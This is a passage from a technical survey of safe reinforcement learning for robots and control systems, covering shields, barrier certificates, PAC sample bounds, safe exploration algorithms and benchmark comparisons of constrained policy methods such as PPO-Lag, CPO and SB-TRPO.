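where $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward per step and $\delta$ is the smallest safety value that any of the relevant safe policies has before scaling. With $R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the factor must be at least 1,010. Rao and colleagues concede that such large factors can make training unstable.

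The safety estimate and the joint estimate depend on each other, and a tiny change in $Q$ can switch the policy and make its safety value jump. The learner therefore updates the safety estimate on a faster timescale. For finite sets of states, actions and disturbances, Rao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to values whose policy stays in the safe set and has the highest return of all policies that do so. The proof assumes, among other things, unbiased updates, suitable step sizes and bounded estimates.

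The convergence theorem also assumes that learning ends up close to a set of estimates that already separate safe from unsafe actions. The proof shows that the idealised learning process stays in this set once it is there, but not that learning reaches the set from every starting point. It therefore does not guarantee safety during early training.

The second assumption is that the safety estimate is clearly negative for every action that could take the system out of the safe set. This is hard to satisfy when outcomes are random, because the estimate is an average. If an action leads to a safety value of 1 with probability 90% and −1 with probability 10%, the average is 0.8, so the action looks safe.

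For larger problems, Rao and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks and tested the result, JointSAC, on 11 simulated control tasks with adversarial disturbances. They trained five policies per task and ran each 300 times. The average safety cost per episode was 0.00 in seven tasks and between 0.01 and 0.03 in the other four. On a hopping robot, JointSAC had a return of 3,267, compared with 1,170 for a policy with a separate safety filter. The policy with the filter had no violations, whereas JointSAC had an average cost of 0.03.

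These results are experimental. The proof for finite problems does not extend to them because, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, approximating with neural networks breaks the strict guarantee. Even 1,500 runs without a violation would be compatible with a failure rate of about 0.2%. The method also requires a continuous safety margin and full knowledge of the current state, which are often unavailable outside a simulator.

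### Keeping safety through policy updates

Developers often retrain a policy when its task changes, and the policy may then stop behaving safely. *SafeAdapt* points out that a shield can hide this problem, because it keeps correcting the policy's actions as the policy gets worse. The paper's method restricts the neural network's parameters rather than the policy's actions.

The method starts with a safe policy and a list of every state in which some action could lead directly to failure. It then looks for a range around each parameter of the policy network such that, with any combination of values within these ranges, the policy picks a safe action in every listed state. During retraining, the method moves any parameter that leaves its range back to the nearest permitted value.

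To check infinitely many networks at once, the program calculates with intervals. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, their product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The program carries such intervals through the network to get a lower limit on the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has $M$ safe actions and their total probability exceeds $M/(M+1)$, the most likely safe action has a probability above $1/(M+1)$. All unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most likely action overall must be safe. With three safe actions, the threshold is 75%. The intervals widen with each layer, so the permitted ranges may be very narrow for deep networks.

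*SafeAdapt* tested this on Frozen Lake, a small grid game in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The holes moved between the first task and the second. After retraining on the second task, the agents returned to the first:

| Retraining method | Safe choices in the listed states, first task | Safe runs, first task | Reward, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
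| Penalty for changing important parameters | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

In this case the guarantee did not reduce performance on the second task, though performance dropped modestly on an 8×8 grid. In another game, where the agent had to avoid poisoned apples, the other two methods made unsafe choices in an average of 7% of the listed states but had no unsafe runs, because their agents never reached the states where those choices occurred. The certificate covers these states too, so it would still hold if the agent started somewhere else.

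The guarantee requires a finite list of states with at least one safe action in each, and an agent that always takes its most likely action. It also covers only the first task. An agent retrained on the second lake will still avoid the holes in the first lake, but the guarantee does not rule out falling into holes in the second.

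## Statistical guarantees when the dynamics are unknown

The shields and barrier functions described so far need a model of the system. Without one, engineers can estimate a model from data or test a policy directly, but an unlucky sample can make a dangerous action look safe. A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee allows for this by giving both a minimum probability of safety and a confidence level for that minimum. Wu and Ong (2026) give a typical example in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*. If their procedure accepts a system, then with confidence at least $1-\delta$, the system has a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ of staying in its safe set for a given number of steps.

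The probability refers to future runs and the confidence to the data. If 100 teams each collect their own data and apply a method with $\delta = 0.05$, on average at most five will get a false bound, and those teams will not be able to tell from their data that it is false.

### What failure-free runs can show

The simplest PAC guarantee comes from running a fixed policy $n$ times and counting failures. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

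$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

Fifteen clean runs exclude only failure rates above about 18%. Three million runs of one minute each would take a single machine almost six years. One failure in $n$ runs raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so showing a risk below 0.1% while allowing for one failure takes about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000.

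Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra runs than lowering the bound on risk. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes ten times as many runs, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes only 4.6 times as many. High confidence matters when the permitted risk is tiny, because a method that produces a false bound one time in 20 is a weak basis for claiming a risk of one in a million.

The calculation also holds only if the team tests one policy. A policy that fails in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. If a team tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) warns about this problem when a method involves several statistical conclusions, and recommends dividing the permitted error among them. Dividing 5% among 20 policies gives each an error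 probability of 0.25%, which requires about 600 runs without a failure per policy.

### A shield built from samples

Testing a finished policy does not make training safer. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to build a shield before training starts. It assumes that a simulator is available but its transition probabilities are unknown.

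The program first tries every action in every state $N$ times and counts how often each next state follows. If a next state follows $k$ times, its true probability is probably near $k/N$, and a Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of probabilities that fit the count:

$$\big[\,\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(\tfrac{\tau}{2};\,k,\,N-k+1),\ \ \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(1-\tfrac{\tau}{2};\,k+1,\,N-k)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}$ is the inverse cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, and $\tau$ is the chance that the interval excludes the true value. The lower limit is 0 when $k=0$, and the upper limit is 1 when $k=N$. If an action leads to failure in 20 of 1,000 samples, the 95% interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%.

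All the intervals must be correct at once, so the program divides the permitted error among them. One of the test tasks has 1,040 states and two actions, so up to 2.2 million transitions are possible. For an overall confidence of 95%, each interval can have only about a one in 43 million chance of being wrong. This widens the intervals only modestly. For a next state that never appears in 1,000 samples, the upper limit on its probability rises from 0.37% to 1.8%.

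The program treats the intervals as the uncertainty set of a robust MDP and computes the worst-case probability of failure, $\beta(s)$, for the most cautious policy. It is 1 in failure states, and elsewhere

$$\beta(s) = \min_a\ \max_{P \in \mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\beta(s').$$

If $\beta$ at the starting state is above the permitted risk $p$, the program cannot build a shield from this data. Otherwise the learner starts with a violation budget of $p$, the probability of failure it is still allowed. At each step it chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and assigns a new budget to every state that might follow. Each new budget must be at least that state's $\beta$, and the worst-case average of the new budgets must not exceed the current budget.

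Suppose a robot has a risk budget of 5%. One action leads onto a ledge with a probability between 10% and 20%, and otherwise to open ground. The worst-case risk is 15% on the ledge and zero on open ground. The action's worst-case risk is therefore $0.2 \times 15\% = 3\%$, so the shield allows it. The robot can keep the other 2% for later, for example by giving the open ground a budget of 2.5%. If the chance of reaching the ledge could be as high as 40%, the action's worst-case risk would be 6%, and the shield would allow it only in a mixture with a safer action.

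Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy within its budget keeps the risk on the true system at or below $p$, provided the intervals contain the true probabilities. This guarantee holds during and after training. If the program has computed $\beta$ exactly, the shield also permits every policy that is safe under all the models in the set. RECREG's fixed limit on the risk at each step is more restrictive, because a learner may need most of its permitted risk at one unavoidable ledge and none anywhere else.

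In practice, their program adds the same margin to the minimum budget of each possible next state, rather than searching through every possible division of the budget. It makes this margin as large as the current budget allows. If the current budget is too small even for a margin of zero, the program replaces the learner's proposal with a safe choice computed in advance.

### Streaming, bombs and Pacman

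Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in three environments, with two versions of each. In the first, the learner keeps a media player's buffer from running empty by choosing between slow and fast downloads. In the second, it moves around a 15×15 grid with bombs, and in the third, it collects coins in a small Pacman maze.

| Task | Failure | Required probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
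| Media streaming | More than 50 fast downloads in 100 steps | 50% |
| Media streaming, random danger | A danger level that changes randomly exceeds 20 | 50% |
| Bomb grid | Entering a bomb square | 50% |
| Bomb grid with medics | Not reaching and staying with a medic soon after a bomb | 99% |
| Pacman | Meeting the ghost | 95% |
| Slippery Pacman | Meeting the ghost, when 10% of moves go wrong | 50% |

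Four of the six tasks allow up to half of all runs to fail, a rate that is acceptable for testing the theory but far too high for use in a plant.

Pacman's coins can be present or collected in up to 268 million combinations, but they do not affect safety. The shield needs only the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost, which gives 4,624 states. Sampling each state 20,000 times would still take more than 92 million samples for each available action.

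The tests used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. For comparison, they included shields built from point estimates, which treat the observed frequency as the true probability. These shields often earned high rewards, for instance in Pacman, but frequently missed the required level of safety with small and moderate samples. An action with a 5% risk of failure has a 60% chance of causing none in ten samples. A shield based on point estimates then treats the action as perfectly safe, and a learner seeking reward will tend to find such actions.

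The robust shields met the required level in the tests. With few samples, they were more cautious than necessary and earned less reward. In slippery Pacman, the intervals were at first too wide to build a shield. With more samples, the reward approached that of a shield built from the true probabilities.

The evaluation used 15 episodes per policy, averaged over three training runs. That is enough to detect a badly unsafe shield, but too few to confirm that a shield is safe. A Pacman policy with a 10% risk of failure, twice the limit, gets through 15 episodes without failing about one time in five. Under the 99% requirement, which allows a 1% failure rate, a single failure in 15 episodes already gives a rate of 6.7%. The claim that the robust shields are safe therefore rests on the proof, and the experiments mainly show what goes wrong without it.

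### Why samples cannot prove that a transition is impossible

If a next state never appears in the samples, its true probability may be zero or merely small. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit for such a state is

$$1 - (\tau/2)^{1/N},$$

which is above zero however large $N$ is. Without further knowledge, the worst-case calculation has to assume that any action might lead straight from any state to failure.

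In the task with 1,040 states, 1,000 samples cannot rule out a 1.8% chance of such a jump at every step, which compounds to 84% over 100 steps. With 20,000 samples, the chance that cannot be ruled out over 100 steps is still about 9%, so a 5% limit cannot be guaranteed even if no such jump exists.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues get around this in two ways. In one version of the tests, the program is given the list of possible transitions. An engineer can often supply this list from physics, since a cart cannot skip ten squares in one step. In the other version, the program is given only a minimum probability $p_{\min}$ that every possible transition must have. If the lower limits on the probabilities of the observed next states add up to more than $1-p_{\min}$, less than $p_{\min}$ remains, so no other next state is possible.

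With $p_{\min}$ at 1%, an action that always leads to the same next state needs about 1,800 samples to pass this test in the 1,040-state task. But the samples cannot confirm that $p_{\min}$ is right. If opening a valve causes an explosion one time in 100,000, there is about a 98% chance that no explosion will occur in 1,800 trials, and the program will then wrongly treat an explosion as impossible.

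### Barrier certificates from sampled runs

A program cannot sample every state when levels and speeds vary continuously, but it can fit a barrier function to a finite set of samples. Scenario optimisation requires a condition to hold for a finite number of sampled disturbances instead of infinitely many possible ones. The theory then gives an upper bound on the probability that a new sample will violate the condition. The bound is looser for a barrier with more adjustable parameters, because a very flexible function can fit the samples without being right elsewhere. Wu and Ong derive several such bounds and use them to describe the trade-off between sample size, model complexity and permitted risk.

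Their guarantee covers a fixed number of steps. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) extends barrier certificates to unlimited operation, and is the first framework to do so for unknown disturbance distributions. It needs only independent samples, whereas earlier scenario methods for random systems typically also needed a known limit on how sharply the dynamics can change. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (2025) points out, however, that collecting many independent runs of a real system may be costly or infeasible.

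In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use barriers to decide what a learner should practise. They first train a policy in the usual way for 100,000 episodes. Meanwhile, a neural network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress images of the system into short lists of numbers, with similar states close together. They then record 1,000 runs, label each safe or unsafe, and fit two linear barriers to the compressed states. One barrier encloses a cautious estimate of the safe region, and the other encloses a generous one.

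The policy's behaviour is most uncertain in the states between the two barriers, so the learner trains on those states next. If the simulator can start from any state, an expert can place the learner there. Otherwise, the program searches the recorded runs for starting points that led to such states, or to similar ones, and trains from those. After another 100,000 episodes, Prashant and Easwaran recalculate the bounds.

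They tested this on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. The table shows their lower and upper bounds on the probability of breaking the safety requirement, at 99.9% confidence:

| Training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 11–41% | 21–48% |
| Second phase, ordinary training | 20–45% | 21–43% |
| Second phase, curriculum adversarial training | 9–24% | 10–19% |
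| Second phase, states between the barriers | 9–18% | 10–15% |

The new method had lower upper bounds than every other method, including four not shown here. Curriculum adversarial training, which uses increasingly difficult disturbances, came close on CartPole. But an upper bound of 15% is still very high for a safety-critical system. More test runs alone would not fix this, since 1,000 runs without a failure would support a bound of about 0.7% at the same confidence.

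The published bounds may also be too low. The underlying theorem, for $N$ runs, $k$ violations and $m$ adjustable parameters, requires

$$\binom{k+m-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+m-1}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \delta.$$

With one parameter and no violations, this reduces to $(1-\epsilon)^N \le \delta$, the condition for $N$ runs without a failure. Prashant and Easwaran calculate their figures with a shorter formula, which in the same case gives a bound of zero regardless of the number of runs. With two parameters, 1,000 runs and no violations, the theorem gives a bound of about 0.9%, compared with about 0.5% from the shorter formula.

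### Exploring safely from a known policy

A learner cannot try every action in every state of a real machine. Theories of safe exploration therefore usually assume a policy that is already safe, though perhaps slow or inefficient, and a model that estimates how uncertain its predictions are. As the learner collects data, this uncertainty shrinks and the learner can show that more policies are safe.

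Much of this theory uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict a function's value along with a margin of error. The margin widens with distance from existing data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), for example, combines such a model with a backup policy that takes over only when necessary.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's development. Early methods safely tuned a few controller parameters and ignored the sequence of decisions. A 2017 extension to continuous systems came with proofs of safety and optimality, but it required resetting the system at every time step. Later algorithms often explored without regard to reward until they had gathered enough information to start on the task, and their performance could be arbitrarily poor until then.

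Wendl and colleagues' own algorithm, SOOPER, works on the task from the start and switches to the known safe policy when necessary. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the safe policy:

$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c_i + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

If the sum reaches the limit $d$, the safe policy takes over. Suppose the limit is 10, the run has accumulated a cost of 4, and there is no discounting. SOOPER then allows an action with a pessimistic estimate of 5, which gives a sum of 9, but not one with an estimate of 7, which gives 11.

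The learner practises in its own model, where a run ends as soon as the safe policy would take over. It then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the safe policy would still earn, so it earns more by avoiding the takeover whenever it can do better by itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect useful data. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high confidence, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and that the average gap to the best policy's return shrinks towards zero.

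SOOPER also trained a policy for a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The initial policy came from a physics-based simulator. Over five repetitions, the final policy earned about twice the initial policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

### Sampling whole models

A pessimistic estimate should cover the worst model that fits the data, but finding that model is usually intractable. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead draw a finite number of complete models at random. Their algorithm, SBSRL, accepts a policy only if its expected cost is below the limit in every sampled model.

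The proof requires that at least one sampled model is close to the real system. If a random model is close enough with probability $q$, the number of models $M$ must satisfy

$$(1-q)^M \le \delta,$$

so at 95% confidence SBSRL needs about $3/q$ models, just as a test needs about $3/p$ runs. The lower limit on $q$ in the proof shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables. If it is 0.1 for one variable, it is 0.0001 for four, which calls for about 30,000 models. For seven variables, the number is about 30 million.

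Even the closest model differs slightly from reality, by up to $\zeta$, so SBSRL lowers the cost limit by a margin of

$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\,\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}.$$

Here $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $T$ the length of a run, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the size of the random noise. For a run of 100 steps with four variables, a highest cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, a model error of $\zeta = 0.001$ gives a margin of 200. No policy could satisfy a limit lowered by that much, since a run can cost at most 100. Reducing the margin to 1 requires a model error of at most 0.000005.

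In each episode, SBSRL chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that pass the safety test in every sampled model and visit sufficiently uncertain states. It runs this policy and uses the new data to narrow the sampled models. Exploration ends when no safe policy visits sufficiently uncertain states. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy used during exploration keeps its expected cost within the limit. The final policy is close to the best one that the learner can reach through gradual, safe changes, so SBSRL may never find a better policy that lies beyond a range of unsafe ones.

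The proof assumes that the initial model's error has a known bound and that some policy is safe, with a margin, for every model within that bound. The guarantee limits expected cost, which is an average, so occasional severe failures can still occur.

In simulations of a pendulum and a cart-pole, SBSRL used 30 sampled models and stayed within the limit at every iteration over five repetitions. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks. For speed, the main tests sampled each transition separately rather than drawing complete models, and the proof does not cover separate sampling.

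The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car controlled by 60 decisions per second. Because of delays in the steering and the motion-capture cameras, the controller also needed recent measurements and commands, 45 numbers in all. Vignola and colleagues first recorded 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes of driving, with a safe but slow policy and used them to train five neural networks as the sampled models. They then trained SBSRL on the car for 75 episodes and repeated this three times.

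The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact. SBSRL improved on the initial policy's reward and kept the average cost within the limit, while a version that used only the networks' average estimate had higher costs. Vignola and colleagues state that the version with neural networks is a heuristic and that the theorems do not apply to it. The policy changed after every episode and the reported costs are averages over the three repetitions, so the results do not show 225 failure-free runs of one policy.

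### Confidence over many updates

A learner that changes its policy many times has many chances to make an unsafe change. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, calculate how many episodes are enough to keep each update within a limit on expected cost. When all the data comes from the current policy, one of their conditions on the number of episodes $n$ is

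$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{\phi}{\hat M}\right)^2 \ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

where $\phi$ is the highest possible total cost of a run, and $\hat M$ is a margin that grows with the distance between the policy's estimated cost and its limit. With $\delta = 0.001$, a margin of a tenth of $\phi$ requires about 1,500 episodes for one update. A margin of a hundredth requires about 152,000. Learning therefore becomes expensive when the best policy lies close to the limit, as it often does.

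With a single constraint, the guaranteed confidence after $H$ updates is $1-2H\delta$. For $\delta = 0.001$, it is 99.8% after one update but only 80% after a hundred. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.00005 gives 95% confidence over 500 updates, and this condition requires only about 39% more episodes per update.

Reusing data from earlier policies can save episodes, but the algorithm has to reweight old runs according to how likely the new policy would be to take the same actions. These weights can become enormous over long runs. In their simulations of a navigating robot and a cart-pole, the researchers kept the weights between 0.8 and 1.2. This sped up learning but biased the cost estimates, and the proof relies on unbiased ones.

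### What voids the guarantee

All these results assume that the system will behave in future as it did when the data was collected. This is often false in practice, although Prashant and Easwaran call it a trivial assumption that training runs represent those in deployment. Suppose a delivery robot completes 3,000 runs in dry weather without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. If it rains on one day in ten and 5% of runs in the rain fail, the true rate is at least 0.5%. Wear, a new payload or a software update can also change the risk.

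When a simulator is inaccurate, taking more samples from it makes the error harder to notice. Suppose a wheel slips 1% of the time in the simulator and 3% of the time on the real floor. After 20,000 samples, the 95% interval runs from about 0.9% to 1.1%. This interval contains the simulator's slip rate but not the floor's, and further sampling only narrows it. Wendl and colleagues account for the difference between simulator and reality by including every model within a stated distance of the simulator. In this example, extending the interval by two percentage points in each direction would be enough. That distance has to be established with evidence from outside the simulator.

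Rare states are a particular problem for guarantees based on whole runs. If a sensor fails in one run in 10,000, 3,000 test runs have a 74% chance of including no such fault. Suppose the policy always crashes when the sensor fails. The bound of 0.1% still holds, because this fault adds only 0.01% to the risk. But if the sensor ages and fails in one run in 100, the risk rises to at least 1%, and the original tests probably did not reveal the weakness.

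Robust shielding avoids part of this problem by directly sampling every state in its model, however rarely a policy would reach it. If the model leaves out the sensor's condition, the shield can still miss the fault. Ordinary testing would take about 10,000 runs, on average, to produce the fault once, but a tester who suspects the sensor can switch it off in the first run.

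## Simulation experiments comparing training methods

Few of the proofs described so far cover large neural networks as developers train them, so researchers usually support a new training method for such networks with experiments. They run several methods on the same simulated tasks and compare reward and safety. The results may depend heavily on the tasks, disturbances and settings chosen.

### The benchmarks and their cost limits

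OpenAI released a set of test tasks called Safety Gym in 2019. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, as now the most widely used benchmark for safe control with continuous actions. In its navigation tasks, a simulated robot has to reach a goal, push a block to a target or drive in circles without touching hazards. In its velocity tasks, a robot has to run fast without exceeding a speed limit. The robot incurs a cost whenever it goes over the limit, according to Narava and colleagues, who used the velocity tasks.

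A violation usually doesn't end the run. Many hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive across, and each step inside one adds to the run's cost. Researchers commonly require an average cost of at most 25 per run. *SGPC* (2026) uses this limit by default in all eight tasks and also tries stricter limits of 15 and 5. If a run lasts 1,000 steps and each step in a hazard costs 1, a limit of 25 lets the robot spend 2.5% of its time in hazards on average.

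In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) consider such limits suitable for wear or battery use, but not for collisions with people, where no violation is acceptable. They set the limit to zero in their experiments.

### Penalties that adjust themselves

Most methods in these comparisons train a policy network, which takes in the state and outputs a probability for each possible action. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to better results than expected become more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm of this kind, limits how much the probabilities can change in one update.

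PPO-Lag combines PPO with the primal-dual rule for adjusting the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the penalty per unit of cost. The rule responds late to changes in cost. If the limit is 25 and the cost starts at 60, $\lambda$ keeps rising until the cost has come down to 25, so the penalty is highest just as the policy meets the limit. The cost then falls well below 25, $\lambda$ shrinks, and the cost climbs again.

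PID Lagrangian methods reduce these swings with a formula from industrial control. If $e_k$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit at update $k$, a simple version is

$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\ K_P\,e_k + K_I\sum_{j\le k} e_j + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})\Big).$$

The sum in the middle plays the same role as the ordinary multiplier. The term with $K_P$ depends on the current excess and becomes zero as soon as the excess does. The term with $K_D$ raises the penalty when the cost is rising quickly, even if it is still below the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds a controller that estimates disturbances to the training process and compensates for them. The paper reports less oscillation than with the ordinary and PID rules, whose forms are special cases of the new rule's.

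### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), published in 2017, checks the limit at every update instead of adjusting a price. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that meet the cost limit $d$ and stay close to the current policy $\pi_k$:

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d, \qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi) \le \delta$$

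Here $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected reward and cost, and $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the action probabilities of the two policies differ. The new policy has to be similar to the old one because the predictions come from the old policy's runs and become unreliable for policies that differ too much from it. If no similar policy meets the limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces the cost most.

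Wagner and colleagues prove that this recovery step can prevent a robot from ever learning its task. Suppose the goal is in a room with a pit, and an untrained robot sometimes falls in when it enters. The robot could learn to steer around the pit, but it can also reduce its falls by staying out of the room. In their small formal example of such a choice, CPO never makes the robot more likely to enter, although the best policy enters the room and never falls.

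Their own method, SB-TRPO, demands only part of the possible cost reduction. If $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost that one update could reach, the new policy must satisfy

$$J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big).$$

If the cost is 40 and one update could reduce it to 32, CPO's recovery step reduces it to 32. With $\beta = 0.75$, the value in the main experiments, SB-TRPO chooses the policy with the highest reward among those with a cost of at most 34. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges to the lowest possible cost and the best reward at that cost, but only for finite problems and exact updates.

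### A comparison on 24 tasks

Tomilin and colleagues built CRAX, a benchmark that runs entirely on a graphics processor, to make large comparisons practical. It has eight types of task at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method on each task in ten independent runs of 500 million steps, each with a different random seed. They counted a method as safe on a task if its final policy had an average cost below 25. The comparison took two weeks, and they estimate that it would have taken close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium.

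Besides PPO-Lag and a PID version, the experiments included four other ways of handling the cost limit. P3O raises a penalty while the policy violates the constraint. FOCOPS solves almost the same problem as CPO with simpler calculations. CRPO improves the reward when the cost is within the limit and otherwise reduces the cost. PPOSauté adds the remaining cost budget to the state.

| Method | Tasks with the highest reward of any safe method | Tasks within the cost limit |
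|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 2 of 24 | 12% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 50% |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 25% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 1 | 79% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| PPO-Lag | 2 | 96% |

PPO-Lag stayed within the cost limit of 25 most often but seldom earned a high reward. P3O won the most tasks but exceeded the limit on more than a quarter of them all. Ordinary PPO won two tasks even though it ignores cost, so the limit made little difference on those tasks.

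*SteinGate* (2026) reports less favourable results for Lagrangian methods. In its experiments, PPO-Lag's cost stayed above the limit for long periods, and CPO's stayed close to or above it. The results may differ partly because *SteinGate* tracks the cost during training, while the CRAX table describes finished policies. A method can therefore do well in the table and still be unsuitable for learning on a real machine.

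Settings unrelated to safety also affect the ranking. PPO has a parameter that limits the size of each policy change. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, the rewards of PPO-Lag, P3O and the PID version on a block-pushing task rose from 25–34 to about 81, which put all three ahead of FOCOPS. A new method can therefore appear better than its competitors because its designers tuned it more carefully.

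Tomilin and colleagues also measured how much results vary between training runs. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With five seeds, an average reward of 50 is compatible with a true value from 39 to 61. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than twenty because the first few runs happened to score similarly. Many papers use only five seeds, which is enough to show large differences but not to rank methods with similar scores.

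All these results come from robots that receive exact measurements of their own state and surroundings. When the robots had to learn from camera images, every method earned less reward and had more difficulty meeting the limit. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, and neither did PPO without constraints.

### A cost limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and a cost limit of zero. They also counted the runs with no violations, which most comparisons leave out. The table shows some of the methods on a hard task in which a small robot has to reach goals among many hazards. TRPO is a forerunner of PPO, and C-TRPO is a variant of CPO.

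| Method | Reward | Average cost | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
| PPO-Lag | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |

The last four methods would all meet the usual limit of 25, but 12% to 32% of their runs included a violation. If the hazards were pits, the robot would be lost in about 12% of runs even with the best of these methods.

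The table also shows how safety reduced reward. The task rewards progress towards the goal, so the negative scores of CPO and C-TRPO mean that their robots moved away from it on balance. SB-TRPO earned a useful reward but was less safe than either. Safety and reward conflicted much less in a task where a hopping robot had to observe a speed limit. CPO and SB-TRPO both earned high rewards there with practically no violations.

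Average cost can even rank two methods in the wrong order. In a swimming task with a speed limit, SB-TRPO had an average cost of 0.87 and CUP, another method, had 0.14. But 98% of SB-TRPO's runs were free of violations, compared with 90% of CUP's. SB-TRPO's violations must have been concentrated in a few bad runs, while CUP broke the limit briefly in more runs. If a single violation destroys the machine, SB-TRPO is the safer choice.

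With a cost limit of zero, the multiplier in Lagrangian methods can only rise, because the measured cost is never below zero. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. Wagner and colleagues also tried a limit of 15 for the other methods. On the easier tasks, this made those methods much less safe without substantially increasing reward. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding further safeguards when using SB-TRPO in practice.

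### Safety critics

A safety critic can veto a dangerous action before the system carries it out. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a neural network to estimate the probability that a state and action will end in failure. If $I(s)$ is 1 in failure states and 0 elsewhere, the estimate should satisfy

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big].$$

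At each step, the SQRL algorithm draws several candidate actions from the policy and discards those with an estimated risk above a threshold. If none are left, it takes the candidate with the lowest estimated risk.

The critic needs examples of failure to learn from, so training starts in a setting where failures do no harm. The learner then moves to a harder task and keeps the critic. The critic's training data comes from policies that already avoid the actions it vetoes. If the data came from an untrained policy without vetoes, the critic would rate even cautious actions as dangerous, because that policy's next actions would often lead to failure.

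In one test, a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to speed up to 0.4. It fell in about 5% of runs while learning the faster gait, and a robot without a critic fell about three times as often. In another test, a robot had to get past two lava pits while random noise disturbed its movements. It took the narrow bridge between them when the risk threshold was 0.2 and went the long way round when the threshold was 0.05. The trade-off between safety and reward was clearest when a robot hand had to rotate a cube. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but the learner without a critic rotated it better.

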